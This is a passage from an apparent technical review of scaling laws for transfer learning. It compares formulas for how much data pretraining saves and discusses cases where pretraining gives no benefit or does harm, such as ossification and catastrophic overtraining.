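| Heart recordings | Diagnostic labels | D_T falls, value not given | D_T rises (0.42 to 2.59), multiplier rises on three of four tasks | Models from about 20,000 to 200 million parameters, training sets of thousands to tens of thousands |
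| Differential equations | Solution of the equation | Gap in error widens | Multiplier falls towards 1 | 64,000 to 256 million parameters, up to about 32,768 examples |
| Particle jets | Class labels | Gap in loss widens | Not reported as a saving | 3,000 to 10.5 million parameters, up to 77 million jets |

Part of the disagreement over model size may arise because the physics studies mostly show a gap in loss or error, while the heart study shows a gap in data. Suppose pretraining lowers a small model's loss by 0.2, and its from-scratch loss falls by 0.1 for each tenfold increase in data. Pretraining then reduces the data needed by a factor of 100. If pretraining lowers a larger model's loss by 0.3, but its from-scratch loss falls by 0.2 for each tenfold increase, the factor is only about 32, so the gap in data is smaller even though the gap in loss is larger. In the low-data Python runs,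 the from-scratch curves for different sizes nearly coincided, so the two gaps moved together. That may not happen in classification, where the benefit of a larger from-scratch network depends on the architecture and on how well the labels constrain the network.

How much the pretraining task gives a model to learn could also matter. In text prediction, loss keeps falling as networks get larger. Recognising six heart abnormalities is a much narrower task, and the supervised heart models stopped improving noticeably beyond about a million parameters when tested on held-out recordings from the pretraining collection. The larger ones may therefore have had little more to transfer than the smaller ones. Pretraining on labels cannot be the whole explanation, because the jet classifiers did so too and their benefit grew with size. But their richest pretraining set had 188 classes, and the differential-equation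 networks had to predict a whole map of values for each example.

Narrow pretraining alone would push the size exponent towards zero. A negative exponent needs another cause, such as poor fine-tuning settings for large models or from-scratch networks that improve with size. Li and colleagues also pretrained transformers without labels, by having them fill in hidden heartbeats, and those models kept improving as they grew. But they fitted the transfer law only to the models pretrained with labels. Fitting it to the unlabelled ones, with the same target tasks and with fine-tuning settings tuned at every size, would show whether the exponent is negative for heart recordings in general or only after pretraining on six labels.

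## Competing formulas and what they imply for the data saved

The 2021 law has no term for the amount of pretraining, and it gives zero transfer when there is no fine-tuning data. Later formulas address one or both problems. Most of them predict the fine-tuned model's loss instead of D_T, so comparing them with the 2021 law requires calculating how much data a network trained from scratch would need to reach the same loss. Only one of the papers attempts this conversion, and its equation contains an error. The savings below therefore come from applying the definition of D_E to the published formulas and are not themselves published results. Depending on the formula, the data multiplier can fall, stay constant or rise without limit as the fine-tuning set grows.

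In all of these formulas, β is the exponent of the fine-tuning data, whereas in the 2021 law it is the exponent of model size.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning as a product

Mikami, Fukumizu and colleagues (2021), in *A Scaling Law for Syn2Real Transfer*, pretrained image networks on computer-generated scenes and fine-tuned them on photographs. Rendered images come with correct labels at no extra cost, so a team can make as many as it likes, but more of them may not help if they look too unlike the photographs. The formula for the test error is

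error = δ (γ + n^−α) · s^−β,

where n is the number of pretraining images and s the number of fine-tuning images. As n grows, n^−α vanishes and only γ is left in the bracket. This remainder is the transfer gap, and no amount of rendering removes it.

Mikami and colleagues chose the formula to meet three requirements:

- With unlimited fine-tuning data, the error falls to zero. (They left out irreducible error for simplicity.)
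- With unlimited pretraining data and a fixed fine-tuning set, the error levels off at a constant.
- With no pretraining, the error is an ordinary power law in the fine-tuning data.

These requirements came partly from a preliminary experiment with ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. On logarithmic axes, error fell in a straight line as fine-tuning data increased, whatever the amount of pretraining, but leveled off as pretraining data increased. As printed, the formula doesn't quite meet the third requirement, because n^−α is infinite when n is zero. Replacing n with n + 1 fixes this.

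A theoretical argument also supports using a product. Earlier theory had mostly considered networks whose pretrained layers stay frozen while a new output layer learns the target task. Fine-tuning can't correct mistakes in the frozen layers, so the error is the sum of a pretraining term and a fine-tuning term. If fine-tuning changes the whole network, pretraining only sets the starting point, and enough target data can correct even a bad one. The pretraining term should therefore shrink along with the fine-tuning term, as it does in a product. Mikami and colleagues proved an upper bound of this form for two-layer networks with a squared-error loss and a penalty for moving far from the pretrained parameters. The bound makes a product plausible for larger networks but doesn't establish it.

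The main experiments don't distinguish a sum from a product either. They covered four pretraining tasks and three target tasks, with 1,000 to 64,000 rendered images, but used only one fine-tuning set for each target, 1% of the available photographs. When s is fixed, both formulas reduce to a constant plus a power of n. The good fits therefore support the levelling-off with more pretraining, but not the multiplication.

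The transfer gap shrank roughly as a power of model size across five networks from ResNet-18 to ResNet-152, which agrees with the 2021 finding that larger models transfer more. Varying the lighting and backgrounds and putting more objects in each scene also reduced the gap. Adding surface textures to the objects increased it, possibly because the networks learned to recognise objects by texture instead of shape.

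### Transfer gaps for five kinds of text

Matthew Barnett of the research organisation Epoch AI applied the same form to language in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, adding an irreducible loss E:

L = (A · p^−α + G) · f^−β + E

Here p is the number of pretraining steps, f the number of fine-tuning tokens and G the transfer gap. Barnett took 15 checkpoints (copies saved at different points in pretraining) of a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, pretrained on the Pile, a large public text collection. Barnett fine-tuned each checkpoint on ten amounts of data from each of five sources, for 750 runs in total. The fine-tuning sets were tiny, from 10 to 1,100 tokens.

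The last column of the table shows how much further the loss above E would fall if pretraining on the Pile continued forever, according to the fitted constants.

| Target data | Transfer gap G | β | E | Further reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional encyclopedia | 2.57 | 0.123 | 0.54 | 2% |
| Statistics textbook | 1.31 | 0.126 | 1.37 | 7% |
| Enron emails | 0.60 | 0.159 | 1.37 | 18% |
| House cat genome | 0.55 | 0.228 | 2.68 | 2% |
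| Recent mathematics papers | 0.17 | 0.059 | 1.76 | 20% |

Barnett reads the gap G as a measure of how far the target is from the pretraining data. The cat genome is a problem for this reading, since DNA is nothing like English but has a smaller gap than a statistics textbook. Barnett attributes this to the genome's high irreducible loss and to how little structure it has for a language model to learn. Random digits would have a small gap for the same reason, since a model has nothing more to learn once it knows that they are random.

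That explanation is reasonable, but it means that G, the learnable loss that remains after unlimited pretraining, depends on how much there was to learn in the first place as well as on distance. The Enron emails were part of the Pile, so their distance from the pretraining data should be close to zero, yet their gap is slightly larger than the genome's. Values of G are also hard to compare because each one multiplies a different power of f. With 1,000 fine-tuning tokens, the gap adds about 0.11 nats to the loss for both the genome and the mathematics papers, although G is three times larger for the genome.

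G is more useful for deciding what to do next with one target. For the encyclopedia, the pretraining term is now very small compared with G. Doubling the pretraining would lower the part of the loss above E by less than 1%, while doubling the fine-tuning data would lower it by 8%. For the mathematics papers, doubling the pretraining would lower it by 8% and doubling the fine-tuning data by 4%. However, doubling the pretraining means processing another 300 billion tokens, while doubling the largest fine-tuning set means finding another 1,100. The value of G for mathematics is also uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 0.00 to 0.17, so the data are compatible with no gap.

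Barnett checked the formula by fitting several variants to the smaller runs on the encyclopedia and using them to predict the larger ones. The five variants in the published comparison are all products, so they don't test whether a product fits better than a sum. The prediction error was 0.126 nats with or without E. This is unsurprising, because with so little fine-tuning data the loss never comes close to its floor.

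### The saving implied by a product

To find D_E, set the loss of the pretrained network equal to the loss of a network with no pretraining. If the formula uses p + 1 in place of p, then having no pretraining means that the first term is simply A, and

(G + A · p^−α) · D_F^−β = (G + A) · D_E^−β.

Solving for the multiplier gives

D_E / D_F = [ (A + G) / (G + A · p^−α) ]^(1/β).

Barnett starts from the same point, but the printed equation for D_E doesn't follow from it. The equation has the fraction upside down and swaps A and G in the term that contains p. It would make D_E always smaller than D_F, so pretraining would always do harm.

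The corrected multiplier doesn't depend on D_F, so if pretraining makes 1,000 tokens worth 50,000, it makes a million tokens worth 50 million. In the notation of the 2021 law, D_T is proportional to D_F and the data exponent is 1, compared with 0.18 for transfer from text to Python. A multiplicative formula can't reproduce the falling multiplier on Python, because such a formula requires the loss above the floor to fall at the same rate with and without pretraining.

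Barnett's fitted constants give these multipliers for the fully pretrained model, first relative to no pretraining and then relative to the earliest checkpoint, which had trained for 256 steps:

| Target data | Compared with no pretraining | Compared with 256 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional encyclopedia | 4 × 10^16 | 5,400 |
| Statistics textbook | 5 × 10^16 | 260,000 |
| Enron emails | 1 × 10^15 | 1.2 million |
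| House cat genome | 2 × 10^8 | 50 |
| Recent mathematics papers | 1 × 10^54 | 3 × 10^23 |

The multipliers in the first column are not credible. For an untrained network fine-tuned on ten tokens, the same constants give losses of 29 to 280 nats, whereas guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of only 10.8. The power law in p therefore cannot hold all the way down to zero pretraining. The earliest checkpoint had already processed half a billion tokens, so the data don't constrain the formula before that point.

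The second column avoids that extrapolation, but most of its multipliers require a different one. Barnett's largest fine-tuning set was 110 times the smallest, so any multiplier above 110 assumes that the fine-tuning power law holds beyond the measured range. Only the genome's multiplier of 50 could be checked against the existing runs. Small values of β also magnify errors, because the ratio of losses is raised to the power 1/β. For the mathematics papers this power is 17, so a 10% error in the ratio changes the multiplier by a factor of five.

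Barnett's exact formula also uses f + 1 instead of f, so the loss stays finite with no fine-tuning data. If m is the multiplier above, D_T is then m − 1 tokens at D_F = 0. This fix is only formal, because the 1 stands for one token, and counting in characters or documents would give a different saving for the same network.

### Evidence from translation and summarisation

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, compared a product directly with a sum. They pretrained models with 1 to 16 billion parameters on pairs of languages, then fine-tuned them to translate from English into German or Chinese, or to summarise news in four languages. Their product has no transfer gap:

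L = A · X^−α · D_F^−β + E

X can be the model size, the amount of pretraining data or the number of parameters added for fine-tuning. Each was fitted separately, because varying all of them together would have taken too many runs.

For model size, the product predicted held-out results better than the sum on both translation tasks. Its average error was 0.0048 against 0.0079 for German and 0.018 against 0.022 for Chinese. The sum was slightly better on summarisation. For pretraining data, the two were almost tied on translation and the sum was better on summarisation, with an error of 0.005 against 0.007.

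These averages combine three ways of fine-tuning, and separating them gives a rough test of the theory from Mikami and colleagues. The theory predicts that a product should describe the effect of pretraining data better when fine-tuning updates the whole network, but in Zhang and colleagues' experiments it did so on only one of the three tasks. The other two methods freeze the pretrained parameters. Prompt tuning trains a few extra input vectors, and LoRA trains small matrices whose product is added to the existing weights. A sum might be expected to do better here, but the sum and the product each fit better in three of the six cases. LoRA changes what every layer computes, so the network isn't frozen in quite the sense the theory assumes. Even so, these results give no reason to prefer a product for pretraining data.

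The amount of pretraining data also varied by a factor of about 3.4 or less, which would make a transfer gap hard to detect. Zhang and colleagues used checkpoints from a single pretraining run for this comparison, which they acknowledge is not ideal.

They trained no networks from scratch, and their formula gives an infinite loss when X is zero, so it has no D_T. It can still express the benefit of a better pretrained model as an amount of fine-tuning data. Doubling X has the same effect as multiplying D_F by 2^(α/β). For fine-tuning of the whole network, the published exponents give:

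| Task | Exponent for model size | Exponent for pretraining data | β | Doubling the model is worth | Doubling pretraining data is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 11 times the data | 2.6 times |
| English to Chinese | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 5.4 times | 2.3 times |
| Summarisation | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.087 | 6.8 times | 2.4 times |

The 2021 exponents imply that doubling the model size is equivalent to multiplying the fine-tuning data by about 4.3, so model size matters a great deal in both experiments. The values for pretraining data have no counterpart in the 2021 law. β is much smaller when parameters are frozen. It is lowest, at 0.015, for prompt tuning on English to Chinese, where the same calculation makes doubling the model size equivalent to multiplying the data by about 4 million, a figure with little practical meaning.

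### Pre-learned data

In *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024) tried to predict which of many available models would do best after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned 30 models, most with 100 million to 7 billion parameters, on translation, headline writing and FLAN, a collection of instructions with answers. The fine-tuning sets ranged from 200 to 1.6 million examples.

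With little data, the loss often fell more slowly than a power law allows. For the smallest GPT-2 model on FLAN, going from 200 to 400 examples lowered the loss by 2%, whereas the last doubling, to 1.6 million, lowered it by 9%. On logarithmic axes the curve starts almost flat and then steepens. A power law with a floor does the opposite, starting steep and flattening as it approaches the floor. Lin and colleagues proposed

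L = B / (D_l + D_F^β) + E.

D_l is the pre-learned data size, which represents what the model has already learned about the task. While D_F^β is small compared with D_l, extra examples barely change the denominator, so the curve is flat. Once D_F^β is much larger than D_l, the curve follows the usual power law. The average fitting error was 0.007, compared with 0.036 for a power law with a floor and an extra outer exponent, which has the same number of constants.

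The improvement was mostly in the weaker models. For OPT-6.7B on FLAN, the errors were 0.0025 and 0.0026, so the extra term hardly mattered. A better fit to the measured range also didn't always mean better predictions. When Lin and colleagues forecast the models' performance on the full data from only 1/512 of it, their formula's forecasts correlated 59% on average with the true results, compared with 52% for the older formula. A straight line through the last few points did better than both, at 66%.

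Despite its name, D_l isn't a number of examples. It is added to D_F^β, so it has the same units as D_F^β. To convert it into a saving, suppose that a from-scratch network follows B / D^β + E with the same B, β and E. Then D_E^β = D_l + D_F^β, and

D_T = (D_l + D_F^β)^(1/β) − D_F.

With D_l = 100 and β = 0.5, the savings are:

| Fine-tuning examples | D_T | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | Undefined |
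| 10,000 | 30,000 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 210,000 | 1.21 |

Unlike the 2021 law, this formula gives a positive saving with no fine-tuning data. As D_F increases, D_T keeps growing but the multiplier falls towards 1, as it did on Python. The exponent of D_T is close to zero with very little fine-tuning data. For large fine-tuning sets, D_T grows approximately as D_F^(1−β), so the exponent here would approach 0.5. A plot of D_T against D_F on logarithmic axes therefore curves upwards under the rectified formula, whereas the 2021 law has a single exponent and gives a straight line.

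D_T grows because of where D_l appears in the formula. If D_l were inside the power, making the loss B / (D_l + D_F)^β + E, pretraining would be worth exactly D_l examples at every D_F. Choosing between the two positions therefore means making a claim about transfer as well as deciding which formula fits better.

### Why D_l is not yet a measured saving

Lin and colleagues trained no networks from scratch, so the assumption of a shared B, β and E is untested. For GPT-2 on FLAN, a curve through four of the published losses has roughly D_l = 92, β = 0.40, B = 357 and E = 0.84, and it also comes close to the other measurements. If the from-scratch curve has the same B, β and E, GPT-2's pretraining is worth about 91,000 examples before any fine-tuning. But that from-scratch curve would have a loss of 44 nats at 200 examples, four times the loss from guessing.

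A real untrained network starts at the loss of random guessing, 10.8 nats for GPT-2's vocabulary, and its curve is also flat at first. Fitting the rectified formula to that curve would give a positive D_l even though the network had learned nothing in advance. With the GPT-2 constants, D_l would have to be about 36 for the curve to start at 10.8 nats. Subtracting that 36 from 92 before converting reduces the saving at zero from 91,000 examples to about 27,000. The bend in a fine-tuned curve is therefore not, by itself, evidence of prior knowledge, since part of D_l would be there without any.

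If the other constants stay the same, a larger D_l lengthens the flat part of the curve, so a model that learned more in pretraining should take longer to reach the power law. But Lin and colleagues observed that stronger models reached it sooner. B, β or E must therefore differ between pretrained models, which makes it harder to believe that a pretrained network and an untrained one share all three.

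The formula also fits some models poorly when the loss at zero examples is included. T5-v1.1-base had a loss of 28.8 on FLAN before fine-tuning, 4.01 after 200 examples and 3.89 after 400. A rectified curve through those three points gives a loss of about 2.7 at 1.6 million examples, but the measured loss was 1.53. The model probably learned what kind of output to produce from the first 200 examples and learned the tasks from the later ones, and the formula's single constant for prior knowledge can't describe both.

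*LENSLLM* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fitted D_l with a term computed from the model. The term uses an approximation of training to estimate how much of the difference between the pretrained model's outputs and the correct answers would remain after a given number of steps. This is an odd substitute for prior knowledge, because the remaining error is larger for a model that knows less, and a larger value in the denominator lowers the predicted loss unless the fitted constants compensate. Zeng and colleagues report good results in choosing models, with correlations of up to 86%, but their term can't be converted into examples saved.

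### Separate terms and a rising multiplier

In *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning*, Yang, Wei and colleagues (2025) give a formula for image classification that adds an irreducible error to separate power laws for pretraining data, model size and fine-tuning data. It is the only formula here that includes all three quantities. They fitted it to small vision transformers with 2.5 to 38 million parameters, fine-tuned on four image datasets.

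The fits are hard to interpret. For classification error, the exponent on pretraining data was between 0.4 and 0.6 on three of the image sets but 10.1 on CIFAR-10. With an exponent of 10, doubling the pretraining data would reduce the pretraining term by a factor of about 1,000, so the term is effectively zero after the smallest amount tested. Another difficulty is that one of the target sets was a subset of ImageNet, the source of the pretraining images.

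If the formula is a sum, extra pretraining lowers the loss by a fixed amount, whatever the amount of fine-tuning data. This has the unusual implication that pretraining saves a larger multiple of the data as the fine-tuning set grows. Suppose the fine-tuning term is 10 / √D and better pretraining lowers the loss by 0.05. To match the better model fine-tuned on 100 examples, the model with less pretraining needs about 111, a multiplier of 1.1. To match it at 10,000 examples, it needs 40,000, a multiplier of 4. At 40,000 or more, it can't match it with any amount of data, because the fine-tuning term is already 0.05 or less and more data can't reduce it all the way to zero. This is reasonable if the pretrained layers are frozen, since fine-tuning can't improve them, but much less plausible if fine-tuning can change the whole network.

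However, freezing layers doesn't guarantee that separate terms are right. In *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models*, Ye, Pan and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of brain scans with 2 to 92 million parameters, froze them and trained linear predictors on top for 12 tasks. More pretraining data helped larger models more. Separate terms for data and model size would make the gain from data the same at every model size, and a simple product would make it smaller in larger models. An interaction like the one in Kaplan's combined law, where a shortage of data matters more as the network grows, fits the pattern better. However, the scores were accuracies and correlations instead of losses, and Ye and colleagues say that their fitted formula can't predict far beyond the range they tested.

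### Runs that would decide between the formulas

The constants in the next table are set so that every formula gives a multiplier of 4 at 10,000 examples. All use β = 0.5 except the 2021 law, which keeps its data exponent of 0.18.

| Fine-tuning examples | 2021 law | Product | Rectified | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 132 | 4 | 121 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.07 | 4 | 1.21 | No amount is enough |

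A single measured saving can't distinguish between the formulas, but measurements across a wide range of fine-tuning set sizes can. The multiplier fell in the Python, language and differential-equation experiments, which favours the 2021 law or the rectified formula over a product or a sum. The heart recordings are the exception, though their exponents are doubtful. A product may still fit the fine-tuned losses of Barnett and of Zhang and colleagues well, because both compared pretrained models only with one another. The formulas disagree when the comparison includes a model without pretraining.

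The 2021 law and the rectified formula are harder to tell apart because their values in the table stay close over four orders of magnitude of fine-tuning data. They differ clearly when there is no fine-tuning data, where the 2021 law gives zero examples saved and the rectified formula gives 10,000. They also differ clearly when there is a great deal of it, where the multiplier minus 1 is three times as large under the rectified formula.

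A decisive experiment would train one network size from random initialization and from a few different amounts of completed pretraining. Separate pretraining runs would be better than checkpoints from one run, because the learning rate hasn't finished decaying at an intermediate checkpoint. Each starting point would need the same series of fine-tuning sets, from zero examples to the point where the from-scratch curve begins to flatten. The from-scratch series would have to extend further, so that every fine-tuned loss can be matched to a measured from-scratch loss. Each series would also need its own hyperparameter tuning.

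The researchers could then calculate the multipliers by interpolation, without assuming any of the formulas. If a product formula is right, the multiplier for each amount of pretraining will be the same at every D_F. If a sum formula is right, the differences in loss will be constant. A falling multiplier would rule out both. The shape of D_T near zero would show whether a straight line on logarithmic axes or the rectified curve describes it better. A further test, stricter than comparing fitting errors, would be to fit each formula to the smaller sets and predict the savings on the larger ones.

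This need not take much computation. Barnett's 750 fine-tuning runs took about 4.8 × 10^16 arithmetic operations in total, less than a millionth of the computation used to train Llama 3 70B. Training the same network from scratch for one pass over 10 million tokens would take about 3.5 times as much as all 750 runs. Adding model size as another variable takes more computation, and Barnett dropped it for that reason. Zhang, Yu and colleagues met a similar difficulty with models that handle images as well as text. In *Scaling Law for Multimodal Large Language Model Supervised Fine-Tuning*, they argue that the best way to divide computation is hard to calculate directly because model size, pretraining tokens and fine-tuning tokens all affect the result. One network size would be enough for the narrower question of how the saving changes with fine-tuning data.

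## When pretraining saves nothing or does harm

None of these formulas can describe harm from pretraining. With enough fine-tuning data, the benefit predicted by the 2021 law and the rectified formula becomes negligible but never negative. In several experiments, however, pretrained networks did only as well as networks trained from scratch, or worse.

### Ossification in small Python models

Hernandez and colleagues found ossification in networks of 1 million parameters with more than 100 million characters of Python, and more data did not remove it. Even with 10 or 100 times D(N), the amount of data a network of that size can use, small pretrained networks performed worse than those trained from scratch, so D_T stayed negative. The team called this ossification because pretraining seemed to harden the weights until they could no longer absorb new information well.

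They also suggested that ossification scales predictably. Their evidence is a plot where the curves for data-rich small models run parallel to the from-scratch baseline once dataset size is divided by D(N), but their fit for D(N) was noisy. In the invented table, the choice of tolerance alone produced an error of a factor of four, which would turn "10 times D(N)" into anything from 2.5 to 40 times. The finding of harm does not depend on the estimate of D(N), because both networks trained on the same amount of Python.

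Hernandez and colleagues cautioned that better tuning might have let the small networks recover from what they called a particularly bad initialisation, and that large models might behave differently. They tested neither possibility. Their few learning-rate scans covered larger models on small datasets, whereas ossification appeared in small models on large datasets.

### Object detectors that catch up

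Computer-vision researchers had already questioned the value of pretraining when target data is plentiful. In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (2018), He, Girshick and Dollár studied object detection, in which a network draws a box around each object in a photograph and names the object. Researchers usually pretrained the network on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million photographs with one class label each, and fine-tuned it on COCO, which has about 118,000 training images with boxes.

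The benefit of pretraining depended on how long training lasted. After 180,000 updates on COCO, a pretrained detector had an average precision of 40.3 (out of 100), against 36.8 for the same detector trained from scratch. After 540,000 updates, the scores were 41.1 and 41.3. Pretraining had saved training time on COCO but no data. If both networks had stopped at the usual fine-tuning length, the saving in time would have looked like a saving in data.

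He and colleagues repeated the comparison on smaller portions of COCO. Interpolating between their from-scratch scores, with image counts on a logarithmic axis, gives approximate data multipliers:

| COCO images | Pretrained | From scratch | Data multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| 3,500 | 16.0 | 9.3 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 26.0 | 25.9 | 1.0 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 | 1.0 |

The first two multipliers are probably too high, because the researchers chose the settings for the pretrained detector and reused them for the detector trained from scratch. When they searched for better settings for the from-scratch detector with 1,000 images, its score rose from 3.5 to 5.4.

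The number of images doesn't determine when a from-scratch detector catches up with a pretrained one. On PASCAL VOC, another detection dataset, the pretrained detector scored 82.7 and the from-scratch one 77.6, despite about 15,000 training images. The number of labelled objects may matter more. VOC has 2.3 per image and COCO about 7, so VOC's total is roughly 35,000, between the 25,000 in 3,500 COCO images and the 70,000 in 10,000. VOC also has fewer categories, so this comparison is only suggestive.

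### From no saving to harm

In the experiments by He and colleagues, the multiplier settled at about 1. Zoph, Ghiasi and colleagues (2020) found in *Rethinking Pre-training and Self-training* that it could fall below 1. They used a stronger detector and heavier data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images to add variety, and trained every network until further training stopped helping. The "better" pretrained network in this table had the same architecture but had also learned from 300 million unlabelled images. The multipliers again come from interpolating the from-scratch scores.

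| Share of COCO | From scratch | Pretrained | Multiplier | Better pretrained | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30.7 | 33.3 | 1.31 | 35.9 | 1.71 |
| 50% | 39.6 | 38.8 | 0.92 | 39.9 | 1.05 |
| 100% | 44.3 | 43.3 | 0.86 | 43.8 | 0.93 |

With the full dataset, ordinary pretraining had the same effect as discarding about 14% of the images. With better pretraining, the switch from helping to hurting came at a larger dataset size, but it still happened. The multipliers are rough because they are interpolated between widely spaced dataset sizes, but the switch is visible in the scores alone.

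Whether pretraining helped or hurt also depended on the data augmentation. On full COCO, pretraining raised the score by 0.3 points with the weakest augmentation and lowered it by 1.0 with the strongest. Going from the weakest to the strongest added 5.1 points for the detector trained from scratch but only 3.8 for the pretrained one.

The ImageNet photographs improved detection when Zoph and colleagues used them for self-training. They discarded the photographs' original labels, used a detector trained on COCO to label the photographs with boxes, and trained a new detector on both datasets. This raised the full-COCO score by 1.3 points, whereas pretraining on the same photographs had lowered it by 1.0. Zoph and colleagues suggest that features suited to classifying a photograph may discard the position information that detection needs. Earlier results from He and colleagues had hinted at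 this, with from-scratch detectors beating pretrained ones by 0.8 to 1.0 points on a stricter measure that counts only closely fitting boxes.

A different pretraining task could reverse the result. Li, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Detection Transfer Learning with Vision Transformers*, compared several ways of pretraining two sizes of transformer on ImageNet before fine-tuning on all of COCO:

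| Pretraining | Base model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9 | 50.7 |
| Class labels | 47.9 | 49.3 |
| Matching altered copies of an image (MoCo v3) | 47.9 | 49.3 |
| Filling in hidden parts of an image (MAE) | 50.3 | 53.3 |

Pretraining with labels reduced the score by 1.0 point in the base model and 1.4 in the large one. Pretraining by filling in hidden parts of images (MAE) increased it by 1.4 and 2.6. Since labeled pretraining also harmed the larger model, ossification may not be confined to small networks. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because MAE pretraining made 1,600 passes over ImageNet while the other methods made 200 or 300, and the researchers tuned the learning rate only on the base model.

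Small networks can also benefit from pretraining when target data is plentiful, as the jet classifiers of Uslu and colleagues did. But each of those runs made only one pass through the data, so part of the advantage may be a head start that longer training would have removed, as it did on COCO.

### Catastrophic overtraining

Recent work on harm in language models has mostly compared longer pretraining with shorter pretraining. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations with human preferences, it did up to 3% worse than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint on AlpacaEval,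 a test of instruction following, and about 2% worse on ARC, a set of science questions. It performed at the level of a checkpoint pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer, Goyal and colleagues called this effect catastrophic overtraining.

In OLMo-1B, harm from further pretraining appeared beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter. It was not observed in 7-billion-parameter models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. If the threshold were proportional to model size, however, a 7-billion-parameter model would reach it only at about 17 trillion, so that result doesn't show that larger models avoid the harm.

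All the OLMo-1B checkpoints came from one run, so the later ones also had a lower learning rate. To separate the two effects, Springer and colleagues pretrained separate models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, reducing the learning rate to zero in every run. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights, models with more pretraining lost more of their ability to predict web text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect. They call this progressive sensitivity. Early in pretraining, the model improves faster than its sensitivity grows, but later the sensitivity grows faster, so further pretraining makes the model worse after noise or fine-tuning.

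Choosing the best learning rate for each model removed part of the harm. Long pretraining still hurt target-task performance on two small classification datasets, RTE and TREC. For Python and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, longer pretraining eventually made fine-tuned models worse at predicting the original web text, but not the target data.

D_T measures loss on the target only, so a model can forget a great deal of general text while its D_T on Python keeps rising. None of these experiments included a from-scratch baseline, so a drop in performance between 2.3 and 3 trillion tokens means that the last 0.7 trillion reduced the saving, not that D_T became negative. A billion-parameter network trained from scratch on the instruction data would almost certainly do much worse than either checkpoint.

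### Learning-rate decay and sharpness

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, linked the sensitivity to the way pretraining ends. Developers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of a run because this reduces the loss. The paper found that it also makes the loss "sharper", so that a small change in the weights raises it more. In SmolLM3-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, sharpness stayed level while the learning rate was constant, which was most of pretraining, and rose steeply once the rate began to fall. Fine-tuning then caused much more forgetting.

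They attribute overtraining to this decay rather than to the number of tokens alone, though they acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. In the controlled runs of Springer and colleagues, the learning rate always ended at zero, yet the longer runs were more sensitive, which suggests that length still matters. But longer runs also spend more updates at low learning rates, so the two explanations are hard to separate without runs that vary length and decay independently.

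*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) varied learning-rate decay directly. Without decay, models with 1 and 8 billion parameters had pretraining losses 0.071 and 0.127 nats higher than the best models with decay. After instruction tuning, with a separate learning-rate search for each model, the models without decay scored 0.3 and 1.1 points higher on average. With 2 trillion tokens of pretraining, the advantage at 1 billion parameters was 0.7 points. These gains are small, but they appeared in every setting tested.

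Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, changed the optimiser so that it looked for weights whose neighbours also had a low loss. For a small change Δ in the weights after pretraining has nearly converged, the increase in pretraining loss is approximately

½ ‖Δ‖² κ,

where ‖Δ‖ is the size of the change and κ is the curvature of the loss in that direction. Forgetting therefore depends on how far fine-tuning moves the weights and on how sharply the loss rises along the way. In a 60-million-parameter model pretrained on 192 billion tokens, the new optimiser reduced forgetting after fine-tuning on code from about 0.5 nats to 0.1, at the same fine-tuning loss. The benefit grew with the length of pretraining. It remained when they compared models with equal pretraining loss, so the new optimiser was not simply acting as a shorter pretraining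 run.

### Three explanations

The experiments point to three possible causes of harm: a poor starting point, sensitive weights and an unsuitable fine-tuning recipe.

The term "ossification" most closely describes a poor starting point, where pretraining leaves the network in a region from which training on the target can't reach the best solution, however much data there is. The failure to recover with 100 times D(N) of Python supports this explanation, as do the detectors that Zoph and colleagues trained to convergence. Li and colleagues turned a loss into a gain in detection by changing the pretraining task while keeping the same photographs and architecture, which suggests that the choice of task can make a starting point poor. For Python, nobody has shown that the small pretrained networks were stuck. Tuning them as thoroughly as the networks trained from scratch would test this directly.

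Sensitive weights are the explanation with the best experimental support in language models, but they explain a different failure. Rofin and colleagues describe overtrained models as more prone to learn new features and forget old ones, which is almost the opposite of having weights too rigid to learn. Forgetting can destroy the benefit of pretraining, but a network that had only lost everything useful should do about as well as an untrained one. That would reduce D_T to zero, whereas a negative D_T requires something harmful to remain.

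Even so, the smallest networks in the 2021 experiment may have been overtrained. Their pretraining text has 24 billion characters, or about 6 billion tokens at four characters per token. One pass would give a network of 1 million parameters 6,000 tokens per parameter, more than twice the ratio at which OLMo-1B began to deteriorate. Pretraining networks of this size for different lengths of time, then fine-tuning them on the same large Python dataset, would show whether longer pretraining increases ossification.

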